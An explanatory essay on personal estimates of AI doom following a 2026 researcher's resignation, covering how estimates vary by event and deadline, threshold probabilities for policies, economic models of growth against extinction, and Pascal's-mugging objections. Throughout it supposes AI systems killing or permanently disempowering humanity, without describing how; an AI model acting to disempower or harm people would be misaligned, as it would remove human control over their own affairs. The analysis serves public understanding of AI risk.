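# Should your own probability of AI doom decide what you do? Estimates, feeling and expected value in activism

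## What is a personal probability of AI doom, and what is the disagreement about?

A personal probability of AI doom, or p(doom), is a person's degree of belief that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who work on AI safety have shared these estimates with each other for years. In September 2026 the general public took up the habit, and with it an older question about how much a person's estimate should influence what they do.

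The disagreement began with two statements on X. On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a thread of seven posts. He had worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage in making a language model) at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Soon afterwards Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and added a number. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views of Coxon's opening post within five days, about 28 times the reach of a comparable resignation from OpenAI in 2024.

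### Who said what

Coxon gave no percentage. In the posts, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes at length, he wrote that those building the technology "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. This is a claim about other people's beliefs, and it says only that AI could kill everyone by around 2030. Hubinger did give a number, writing "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", which refers to the death of all humans by about September 2036. In a second post he called the risk from present models low. He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arising from systems that improve their own successors. As Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out, the >10% estimate is his alone; Anthropic has not adopted it.

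Reporters soon mixed up the two men's claims. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and attributes both to Coxon, although the text credits Hubinger correctly. The Canadian paper L'Express reported that Coxon himself was convinced of a 10% chance within ten years. Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, quotes Coxon's deadline accurately but extends it to a decade in the headline. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the summary has "this decade" but the article has "within the next decade".

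The slip from "the next decade" to "this decade" is bigger than it looks. When Hubinger wrote, the end of 2030 was a little over four years away. Suppose the danger were the same every year. A 10% chance over ten years then works out at about 1.05% a year, which gives roughly 4.4% by the end of 2030. A 10% chance by the end of 2030 works out at about 2.4% a year, more than double. (Hubinger never claimed that the danger is constant, and since his worry concerns systems that do not exist yet, he presumably thinks it isn't.)

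### The terms

A personal probability is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that one person holds. It differs from a measured frequency. An insurer can count house fires and divide by the number of houses; nobody can do that with extinctions caused by AI. Hubinger's figure expresses a comparison instead. He regards the death of everyone within ten years as more likely than drawing the single red ball from a bag of ten. Betting odds, the usual way of giving such a number some teeth, are no help here, because nobody would be left to collect. (Whether a number that someone makes this way deserves any trust is a separate matter: Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that stating it implies an expertise nobody has.)

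The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if one performs the act:

$$EV(a) = \sum_i P(o_i \mid a)\, V(o_i)$$

Suppose a ferry ticket that allows changes costs 20 more than one that does not, and a traveller who has to change plans without it must pay 100 for a new ticket. If the chance of a change is 30%, the flexible ticket saves 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average, for a net gain of 10. At 10%, it loses 10 on average. The traveller should buy it whether the chance is 25%, 50% or 90%, so there is no need to work out which of the three is right. In decisions about AI, p(doom) corresponds to the chance of a change of plans. The calculation also depends on what the person gives up by acting, how large the loss would be, and how likely the act is to prevent it.

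L'Express, citing a 2023 New York Times article, traces the first use of the term to a Boston programmer in 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, later popularised it.

### One person, several figures

Anyone who states a p(doom) has to choose an event, a deadline and a condition, but speakers often leave at least one of them unstated. Different choices can change the figure a lot, even if the speaker's beliefs stay the same.

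Anna, an invented person, thinks that only superintelligence could cause human extinction or disempowerment, a future in which people survive but permanently lose control over their affairs. She thinks either outcome would follow soon after somebody built it. She gives a 40% chance that somebody builds it by 2036 and a 90% chance by 2100. If it is built, no matter when, she puts the chance of extinction at 25% and of disempowerment at 20%. Her probability of extinction by 2036 is therefore 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%. Her other figures are calculated the same way.

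| | Extinction | Extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 10% | 18% |
| By 2100 | 22.5% | 40.5% |
| If superintelligence is built | 25% | 45% |

All six are honest answers to "what is your p(doom)?", and the largest is more than four times the smallest. If a newspaper printed 10% for Anna and 45% for a neighbour with exactly the same beliefs, Anna would look like a moderate and the neighbour like an alarmist.

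Published probabilities of AI doom can refer to different events. The essay *On AI Doom* lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 25% and Elon Musk at 20%, but Amodei's figure is for a "really, really bad outcome" and Musk's is for human extinction, a much narrower event. Amodei's higher figure therefore doesn't show that he is more pessimistic. The newsletter Interconnects credits Hubinger with at least specifying the event he means, and complains that people in AI safety use "existential risk" to mean very different things. It considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing but thinks AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, deserve debate, so expressing its view would take separate probabilities for extinction and for lesser disasters.

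Coxon's interviews show the same drift, without any percentages. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of the following year, told WIRED that an alignment failure could bring catastrophe within a few years, and told CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now. These statements are consistent because loss of control, catastrophe and extinction are different events, but a listener who calls all three "doom" will think he keeps changing his mind.

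The condition causes at least as much trouble as the event. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) marks the anniversary of the book of the same name, whose title is a conditional claim. A reader could fully accept that claim and still have a low p(doom) because they expect governments to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI. A commenter on an article by the writer Richard Hanania argues that some optimistic forecasts probably assume a future ban or other restriction, so it would be a mistake to cite them as evidence that no restriction is necessary.

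Some people have responded by declining to give a p(doom) or by calling for an end to talk about it. In *Varieties of doom*, a commentator resolves to give no public number, at least until he has explained seven morally distinct layers of doom. The outermost is a kind of ennui, in which machines satisfy every human desire better than other humans do and social life loses its point. That outcome would be grim, but everyone would still be alive. Isaac King titled his essay on the ambiguity *Stop talking about p(doom)*.

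### The spread of current estimates

Estimates of AI doom differ in the event and deadline they cover, and not every source gives both. A December 2024 survey of AI researchers, probably the one the research group AI Impacts conducts, covered extinction or extreme disempowerment. Hanania reports a median of 10%, with a quarter of respondents at 1% or lower and a quarter at 25% or higher, some as high as 100%; he gives no deadline. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, uses AI systems as forecasters. Tim Harford reports in a September 2026 Financial Times column that their estimate of the chance of AI killing about a billion people is under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Their estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is 8.5%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a p(doom)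 of 10% was "not unreasonable", and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

Part of this spread is real disagreement. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it has also killed a billion people by 2050, so anyone who accepts the AI forecasters' figure has to put Hubinger's event below 5%. He puts it above 10%. The researchers' median of 10% need not conflict with the Outlook, since disempowerment may kill nobody and the respondents may have had a much later date in mind.

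### Two views of what the figure is for

Two days after the thread appeared, Fortune reporter Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had left out the essential question of what people should do about his warning. There are two broad views on how a person should answer it.

On one view, the exact figure matters less than taking the risk in and acting on it. Few people who answer 10% could explain why they didn't answer 7% or 15%, and most people would leave a building over a far smaller risk than a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies. If two people accept such a figure and only one acts, the difference is probably whether the danger has become real to them. Coxon tries to make it real to readers of his thread. He complains that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and ends by asking researchers to consider what the next few years "will actually feel like".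 Dony Christie, who organised a picnic for San Francisco's AI scene in a park between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, told Marketplace that he hoped to encourage "skillful fear, skillful action in the face of danger". Another guest, the protest organiser Elliot Callender, had decided to spend the rest of his life making sure that AI does not kill everyone, a decision that does not depend on a more precise estimate.

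The other view is that people should act on expected value, whatever their exact probability of doom. Someone can be convinced of a danger and frightened by it without knowing which actions would help. Coxon himself gives an example that is awkward for the advocates of feeling. He writes that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but build anyway, because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but, as paddo observes, he proposed pacing development, while Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving capabilities. Both men are alarmed, but they disagree about what rivals would do and what a halt would achieve. To calculate expected value, people at least have to state such assumptions.

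It also allows for people who want drastic measures without having a high p(doom). Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, is relatively unworried about extinction, but he told Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he supports a pause in AI development. His main concern is that a handful of companies will wield extremely powerful AI and enfeeble the public. Those harms go into the sum along with extinction and can outweigh a small probability of it.

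Both camps can therefore accept that the exact figure often decides very little, but they disagree about what should guide people instead. In another comment on Hanania's article, a reader argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, a view that someone in either camp could hold. Harford wonders whether the ritual of exchanging estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them.

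Two people might both put the probability of extinction by 2036 at 10%. One is calm about it and has an offer to help a legislator draft safety rules for AI companies. The other lies awake at night and can think of nothing to do that would change the outcome. Someone who thinks feeling comes first will worry about the calm person, who may well let the offer lapse, and will think the sleepless one already has most of what they need to act. Someone who reasons from expected value will tell the calm person to take the offer however they feel, and will tell the sleepless one to look for a better option before trying to feel the danger more strongly.

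## Does it matter whether the figure is 5% or 90%?

When someone is deciding whether to support a policy against AI catastrophe, all they may need to know about their p(doom) is whether it exceeds a certain level, called the policy's threshold probability. For the flexible ferry ticket, the threshold was a 20% chance of a change of plans, above which it was the better buy.

### Where the threshold comes from

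Let L be the loss if the catastrophe happens, C the cost of the policy, and r the fraction of the risk that the policy removes. Without the policy, a person who puts the probability of catastrophe at p expects to lose pL. With it, they expect to lose p(1 − r)L, and they also pay C. The policy is worth supporting when

$$p\,r\,L > C, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

Suppose a treaty would slow work on the most powerful AI systems. Its harm would equal 1% of L, mostly from delayed growth and medicines, and it would remove a fifth of the risk of extinction by 2036. The threshold is therefore 0.01 / 0.2 = 5%. Three people who put that risk at 10%, 60% and 90% should all support the treaty, without first having to agree on the risk.

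Now suppose the treaty has loopholes and removes only a fiftieth of the risk. The threshold rises to 0.01 / 0.02 = 50%. The person at 90% still gains 0.8% of L on balance and the person at 60% gains 0.2%, but the person at 10% loses 0.8% and should oppose it, even though their estimate hasn't changed. If the treaty removes less than a hundredth of the risk, the threshold goes above 100%, and even someone certain of doom should vote against it.

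The example assumes that all three agree about r, but real people often don't. Someone may be at 90% because they think the problem is close to insoluble. If they expect the treaty to remove only 1% of the risk, they would give up 1% of L to save 0.9%, so they should turn it down. A person at 10% who expects it to remove a fifth of the risk would save 2% of L, so they should sign.

### The case for not caring

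The best-known short version of the argument is a post on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century is enough to make AI the most important existential risk, because the others, such as nuclear war and pandemics, each seem to be below 1%. On this view, where the figure lies between 1% and 99% makes very little difference to priorities, or to strategy, since people need to try as many approaches as possible, and quickly, in either case. The post challenges readers to name a project they would firmly exclude at 1–10% and include at 90–99%.

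Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in the same way about a particular policy. She thinks a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe is more than enough to justify trying to get AI development paused. Differences above that level are worth keeping track of, in her view, but generally shouldn't change what anyone does. (Her own estimate is far above 5%, and she suspects that fear has pushed it up.)

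The LessWrong post's challenge can be answered, though the answer does little damage to its main point. A research grant is a tiny sacrifice compared with the loss of everyone, so it is worth making even at a very low probability of doom, and practically anyone who takes the danger seriously will support it. A permanent worldwide ban, enforced by inspections and if necessary by force, demands a much greater sacrifice and so needs a higher probability to justify it. A person at 2% could reasonably fund the grant but reject the ban, while a person at 90% could reasonably want both.

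In the comments, a reader called Dagon objected that people disagree even about the order of magnitude, with some saying 1% in ten years, some 1% in eighty, and some closer to 0.1%. Dagon added that the biggest risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on, because its size still has to be multiplied by how much anyone can change it. The writer accepted that "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" was a better way to put the claim. This concedes more than it seems to, because 1% and 99% are about two orders of magnitude apart.

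The writer also argued, incorrectly, that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% makes the future ten times more valuable in expectation, as does cutting it from 99% to 90%. The first cut raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99%, an improvement of a tenth, and only the second, which raises it from 1% to 10%, multiplies it by ten. The two cuts are still worth the same amount, because each adds nine percentage points to the chance of survival. But a single policy is unlikely to be capable of both, since the first cut removes nine-tenths of the risk and the second removes one-eleventh.

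### When the figure changes the sign

The most forceful reply to the post came from a commenter who works on prioritisation, which means deciding which problems should get money first. The commenter thought robust, broadly credible estimates would be worth more than billions of dollars spent on reducing the risk. Budgets depend on such estimates, and so does the standard a project must meet when it competes with projects in other fields. The estimates also affect how long a company will delay a release for safety testing and whether researchers prepare in advance at all.

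The commenter's more serious claim is that the figure can determine whether an act is good or bad. The example is racing to build advanced AI before somebody else does. Racing makes an accident more likely and an unfriendly winner less likely, so whether it does more good than harm depends on how those two dangers compare.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that racing lowers the chance that a hostile power gets there first by 20 percentage points, and that a hostile winner would be a tenth as bad as extinction. Racing then gains 2% of L. Suppose it also raises the probability of accidental extinction by a tenth of its starting value. For someone who starts at 5%, the risk rises to 5.5%, which costs 0.5% of L, so racing comes out ahead. For someone who starts at 90%, it rises to 99%, which costs 9% of L, so racing does more harm than good. The break-even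 point is 20%. Two people on opposite sides of it will each regard the other's project as harmful, as well as disagreeing about how much to spend.

The post's author answered that any probability above 1% should settle the sign of the expected value, because a 1% chance of extinction should make companies and governments very cautious. That works if caution and speed are the only considerations. But a government that believes its rival will be careless sees racing as the cautious option, and telling it that the risk exceeds 1% won't change its mind.

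### The figure as a first question

Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, routinely asks his guests for their p(doom). He grants that if everyone agreed on something between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% and 70% would waste a debate. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. Some get stuck on whether such probabilities mean anything, and others give a figure like 0.1%. He concludes that the answer gives perhaps one bit of useful information, as much as a single yes-or-no answer, and that this bit is important to get early.

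Shapira's best example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball. He found their disagreement much clearer once Tegmark said his p(doom) was above 90% and Ball said his was below 0.1%. The threshold formula explains why. If a policy removes a fifth of the risk, someone at 90% should accept a cost of up to 18% of L, while someone at 0.1% should accept at most 0.02%. Hardly any serious restriction on AI will have a cost low enough for the second person to accept and still be worth discussing for the first.

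Shapira assumes that guests' policy views follow from their probabilities. The influence could also run the other way, since people may settle on a low figure because they dislike regulation, or a high one because they want a ban. A correlation between probabilities and policy views wouldn't show which influences the other. Asking for a guest's probability would still be a quick way to find out where they stand on policy.

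Mikhail Samin defends the number on similar grounds in *In partial defence of p(doom)*. If someone who builds AI at a leading company tells him less than 1%, he concludes that they probably don't know the arguments and explains the situation to them. If they tell him 80%, he talks instead about what someone in their job should do. He finds the number of little use between two people who both know the basics, and would rather they discussed how the world might survive.

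Samin's own figure also shows how easily one can put the wrong number into the formula. He puts the probability of doom at around 80%, and most of the remaining 20% comes from the possibility that the US government will stop anyone from creating superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Someone deciding whether to support that policy needs the probability of doom without it, which for Samin must be close to 100%. Using 80% would understate the policy's value, because that figure already includes the chance that the policy is adopted.

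The figure also matters for a more practical reason, which is that it may affect whether people support the cause. One campaigner reports that many people are willing to go ahead with superintelligence if there is "only a 10%" chance of extinction, but very few will accept 90%. So he tells them his actual estimate, about 90%, and is prepared to be accused of crying wolf if things turn out well. This is one person's impression from his own arguments. If he is right, though, many members of the public have thresholds somewhere between 10% and 90%, and the figure decides whether they join Elmore, even though she considers it irrelevant above 5%.

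He thinks such people are being irrational. Another commenter suggested that they might have different values, such as caring less about the distant future. He rejected this because the catastrophe he expects is not distant.

### Thresholds depend on values

A person's values affect C and L. Someone who regards state control of technology as an injury in itself will add that injury to C. If this raises C for the invented treaty from 1% of L to 6%, the threshold rises from 5% to 30% without any disagreement about AI. Other benefits lower the threshold. If a treaty also prevents B worth of harm short of extinction, the threshold is (C − B) / (rL), which reaches zero when B equals C. That is the position of someone like Stephen Casper, who supports a pause but is relatively unworried about extinction.

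Elmore believes that the first of these effects has distorted the whole debate. She says many people in AI safety are libertarians who feel that developers have a right to build what they like unless disaster is nearly certain, so they talk themselves into near-certainty to justify asking for regulation. She doesn't share that premise, so she can act on a lower figure. She points out that governments regulate kitchens even though any given sandwich from a dirty one probably won't poison anyone.

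A commenter with several years' experience of AI safety groups didn't recognise Elmore's description of the community, and said that people there commonly argue that even a 1%, 5% or 10% chance justifies taking the danger very seriously. The commenter also looked briefly for anyone who had dismissed a 10–25% risk on libertarian grounds and found nobody. Elmore cited one well-known essay as an example of the attitude she meant. When the commenter disputed her reading and asked for other examples, she named none, and replied that she had been going on memory and would take the commenter's word about the essay. Her account of why some estimates are high therefore has little evidence behind it. Even if it is wrong, a person who gives more weight to developers' freedom still needs a higher probability before restricting it.

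In February 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, so far as those have answers. He said his own might be as high as 0.02. One of the first commenters objected that nobody could reasonably put the actual danger below 0.3, which would make continuing with AI a bad bargain by Aaronson's standard.

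Many readers took the 2% for an estimate of the danger. In a second post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson corrected them, then gave an actual estimate that happened to be about the same. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central causal role in human extinction at roughly 2%. Because that risk is right at his limit, comparing the two barely helps him decide whether to proceed. He leans towards proceeding, "with extreme caution", because he thinks the race is at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity.

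### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates what such a limit should be under various assumptions. (The LessWrong post *chad jones paper modeling ai and x risk vs growth* equates his cut-off with Aaronson's Faust parameter.) He starts with an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year, and that multiple rises as people get richer. Society should keep the AI running until the multiple equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

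If the risk is 1% a year, the multiple has to rise from 6 to 10 before society should switch the AI off. Under logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, this takes 40 years of growth and makes people 55 times richer. The total chance of extinction over those 40 years is about one in three, and under the model society should accept it. If the risk is 2% a year, the multiple only has to reach 5, which it already exceeds, so society should switch the AI off at once. Jones says that both risk figures are made up. Still, the example is a problem for the view that precision between 1% and 99% is unnecessary, because moving from 1% to 2% changes the recommendation from running the AI for 40 years to switching it off immediately.

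His second model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble. If welfare is U₀ without AI and U₁ with it, and the AI kills everyone with probability δ, then using it makes sense when (1 − δ)U₁ exceeds U₀. The highest acceptable risk is

$$\delta^* = \frac{U_1 - U_0}{U_1}$$

This is the threshold formula with r = 1, because refusing the AI removes all of the risk. Refusing means giving up a benefit of U₁ − U₀, and the loss in a catastrophe is U₁. Jones computes the threshold for different degrees of risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

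| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or more, consumption can only make a life so good, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to that limit. Even infinite wealth then justifies only a small gamble. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, however, doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the value of extra years isn't limited in the way the value of extra goods is.

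Whether someone at 5% and someone at 90% should agree depends on what they expect from AI if it goes well. With a risk aversion of 2, fast growth and no medical gains, both should refuse the gamble, though it is a close call for the person at 5%. If AI also halves the death rate, only the person at 5% should take it. Caring more about the future can make people either more or less cautious. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the infinite-consumption case, the highest acceptable risk of doom at a risk aversion of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises from 30.4% to 91.2% if it does.

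These cut-offs compare using AI with never using it, so they don't apply to a pause. Jones notes that waiting until the risk is lower may be better than either. A pause gives up only the benefits lost through delay, so a lower risk is enough to justify it. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people feel the first is worse, and for them all of the cut-offs are too high.

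Because people will die while superintelligence is delayed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He counts only the interests of people already alive, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises people's life expectancy at any risk up to 97%. (A 3% chance of survival raises the average if survivors live more than about 33 times as long.) His later models also consider how unevenly the extra years might be distributed and whether the thousandth year is worth as much as the fiftieth. All of the models leave out the people who would never be born. In a note at the top of the LessWrong version, Bostrom says that he set their interests aside for reasons of length and that a full verdict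 would have to include them.

People disagree widely about what probability of doom is acceptable, and some reject the question. An informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for the lowest p(doom) at which developing human-level AI becomes unacceptable. The median answer was 1%, but only five to seven people replied, too few to represent the forum's users. The poll's organiser answered 80%, partly because he counts a bloodless loss of human control as doom and thinks life under it could still be fairly good. One respondent refused to answer because he thought the question amounted to asking how many people one is willing to kill in expectation. Even a 0.01% chance comes to about 800,000 expected deaths, and he argued that nobody has the right to take that risk for everyone else. The organiser wondered whether a vote at the United Nations would make a difference.

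### How much to spend

Spending money on AI safety is easier to justify than giving up AI, and Jones arrives at much lower thresholds for it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will go ahead and asks what share of national income should go into making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

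In his model it makes sense to spend nothing only if

$$\xi \times T \times W < 1$$

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is the value of the lives at stake in the removable part, measured in years of GDP. His starting values are a one-time extinction risk of 1%, half of it removable, with ξ at one half and T at ten years. W comes to 0.6 and the product to 3, well above the limit. Since W is proportional to the risk, the threshold is about a third of 1%. At a risk of 0.1%, the right amount to spend is zero.

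Above the threshold, the figure affects how much to spend. The best yearly spending is 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 0.5%, 15.8% at 1% and 23.2% at 2%. Quadrupling the risk slightly less than triples the budget, because the first measures remove most of the removable risk and each further dollar achieves less. All three budgets are enormous by present standards. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that even 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and that nobody has to believe in a 90% risk to want to act, since a 1% risk already justifies large measures.

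That fits Elmore's position well, but in the model, spending isn't always worthwhile. Jones ran ten million simulations, varying the risk between 0% and 2% along with the other uncertain quantities. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, either because the risk was negligible or because money could do little to reduce it.

At the same $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the invented treaty, at 1% of L, would cost about $34 trillion, more than a year of US output. A programme that takes 1% of GDP for ten years would cost roughly a tenth of that. Its threshold is just under 0.5% if it removes a fifth of the risk, and just under 5% if it removes a fiftieth. Most people who worry about AI at all put the risk well above the thresholds for measures of this size.

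### What a better estimate would be worth

A more precise estimate has value only if it could change a decision. Suppose a government thinks closer study is equally likely to put the risk of extinction by 2036 at 8% or 12%. The treaty that removes a fifth of the risk is worth signing if the risk is above 5%, so the government should sign either way, and the study has no value for this decision.

Suppose instead that the two candidates are 2% and 18%. The average is still 10%, and without a study the government should still sign. But if the answer is 2%, signing costs 1% of L and saves only 0.4%, a net loss of 0.6%. A study that reveals this in time avoids the loss in half of all cases, so it is worth 0.3% of L. At $10 million per American life, that is about $10 trillion. On these assumptions, the commenter who preferred credible figures to billions of dollars understated their value. The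 hard part is making the study credible, because it is worth that much only if the people who make the decision believe it.

Money could also go into finding out r. Suppose a government is settled on 10% but thinks the treaty equally likely to remove a fifth of the risk or a fiftieth. Signing without knowing which gains it 0.1% of L on average. If it could find out first, it would sign only if the treaty would remove a fifth, and would gain 0.5% on average. Finding out is therefore worth 0.4% of L, somewhat more than the study of the risk itself. Yet when Dagon asked how much anyone can change the danger, the LessWrong poster agreed that the question mattered but knew of no work estimating how far different projects would reduce it.

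## How much can one person change the outcome?

In the threshold formula, the probability of catastrophe p always appears multiplied by r, the fraction of the risk that a policy removes. The product is the difference the policy makes. One person's act makes a difference too, which is the probability of catastrophe if they don't act, minus the probability if they do:

$$D = P(\text{doom} \mid \text{not acting}) - P(\text{doom} \mid \text{acting})$$

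Suppose an act lowers the probability of a catastrophe by D and uses resources worth c. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of L, the act has positive expected value when DL > c. The person's p(doom) doesn't appear in that condition, so it matters only as far as it affects D.

The calm person with an offer to help a legislator and the sleepless person who can think of nothing to do both put the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10%. Suppose the calm person's help would raise the chance that a bill passes from 30% to 31%, and that the bill would remove a fiftieth of the risk. The help would then reduce the chance of extinction by D = 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 50,000. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 160,000 lives in expectation, which is a lot for a few months of drafting. A p(doom) of 20% would double that figure. But the guess about the bill is much less certain than the guess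 about doom. One more adviser might raise the bill's chances by only a hundredth of a percentage point, or not at all. The sleepless person's D would be zero even at a p(doom) of 90%, because they can think of nothing to do.

### A high risk can still be a Pascal's mugging

A Pascal's mugging is a demand for a sacrifice justified only by a tiny probability of an enormous gain. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger gets Blaise Pascal's wallet by promising a reward so large that it outweighs Pascal's disbelief. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger returns and uses research on existential risk to rob Pascal's descendant. Sceptics sometimes dismiss work on AI safety as a Pascal's mugging. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the philosopher Thornley (2026) argues against the common reply that it can't be one because p(doom) is high.

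He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance he can do it is 1 in a bajillion, but the stranger points out that the coin will settle the fate of 10 bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that the chance of hell is 50%, so the outcome he is offering to prevent is not improbable.

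That 50% barely affects the decision. The stranger makes a difference only if he really has the power and the coin would otherwise have landed tails, so D is half of 1 in a bajillion. Multiplying D by 10 bajillion people gives five people saved from hell in expectation. Someone who maximises expected value should apparently hand over the wallet, yet most people would keep it, even if they learned that hell was 90% likely.

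One commenter thought that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually discussing what society should do, and assume that society could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley accepted this assumption for the world as a whole or for the US government, but he thought that for an individual, the step from "doom is likely" to "you can probably avert it" was much too doubtful to leave unstated.

He still thinks that one person's chance of averting doom is high enough to take seriously. He argues that the outcome is undecided and that any reader is at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. This is weaker support than he suggests, because if each of four people passes on a hundredth of the influence that reaches them, only 1 part in 100 million arrives. A commenter with experience of policymakers gave a better reason. They reported that policymakers are fairly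 easy to meet and already distrust big technology companies, and that one conversation with them or their staff does more than almost anything else. That is one person's impression, but it at least relies on direct contact instead of a chain of acquaintances.

D can also be negative. Another commenter pointed out that the stranger in the alley either helps or does nothing, whereas people who work on AI safety might cause the disaster they want to prevent. Most people in the field apparently believe that some respected projects raise the risk, though they disagree about which ones. Let a be the chance that an act rescues a future that was heading for doom, and b the chance that it ruins a future that was heading for survival. Then

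$$D = pa - (1-p)b$$

and the act helps only if p exceeds b / (a + b). If rescue and ruin are equally easy, the break-even point is 50%. If ruin is nine times as easy, it is 90%. A pessimist will therefore find risky acts more attractive than an optimist does, because a pessimist sees fewer good futures left to spoil.

### Where effort counts most

A pessimist should expect to make more or less of a difference than an optimist depending on how effort affects the risk. There are two simple models of that effect.

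In the log-odds model, a given effort always moves the log-odds of doom by the same amount. The log-odds are ℓ = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at a probability of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. To find the effect on the probability, solve for p and differentiate:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{d\ell} = p(1-p)$$

If the probability of doom is p, an effort that lowers the log-odds by a small amount δ lowers the probability by about p(1 − p)δ, which is largest when p is 50%. Similarly, one more person in a tug of war changes the result only if the teams are almost equally strong, which is unlikely when one side is the clear favourite.

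In the proportional model, the effort removes a fixed fraction f of the risk, so it lowers the probability of doom, p, by fp. For example, if doom can come only from a single mistake and an inspector has a 1% chance of catching it, the inspector is more useful when the mistake is more likely.

| Probability of doom | Gain in the log-odds model | Gain in the proportional model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099δ | 0.01f |
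| 10% | 0.09δ | 0.1f |
| 50% | 0.25δ | 0.5f |
| 90% | 0.09δ | 0.9f |
| 99% | 0.0099δ | 0.99f |

Someone who puts the probability of doom, p, at 10% hardly needs to choose between the models, because 1 − p is close to 1 and the two gains have almost the same form. The choice matters a great deal for pessimists. Someone who moves from 90% to 99% should expect their work to achieve about a ninth as much under the log-odds model, but a tenth more under the proportional model.

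Which model fits depends on why the person is pessimistic. Suppose there are three independent dangers, each with an 80% chance of killing everyone. The chance of survival is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. Eliminating one danger raises it to 4%, a gain of 3.2 percentage points. If that danger were the only one, eliminating it would gain 80 points. Someone who expects doom because many things can each go fatally wrong should therefore expect much less from fixing one of them than someone worried about one big problem.

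*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* is wrong to describe cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% as equal tenfold gains, but the two cuts do take the same effort in the log-odds model. Each divides the odds of doom by exactly 11 (from 1:9 to 1:99, and from 99:1 to 9:1).

### Forecasts that depend on what people do

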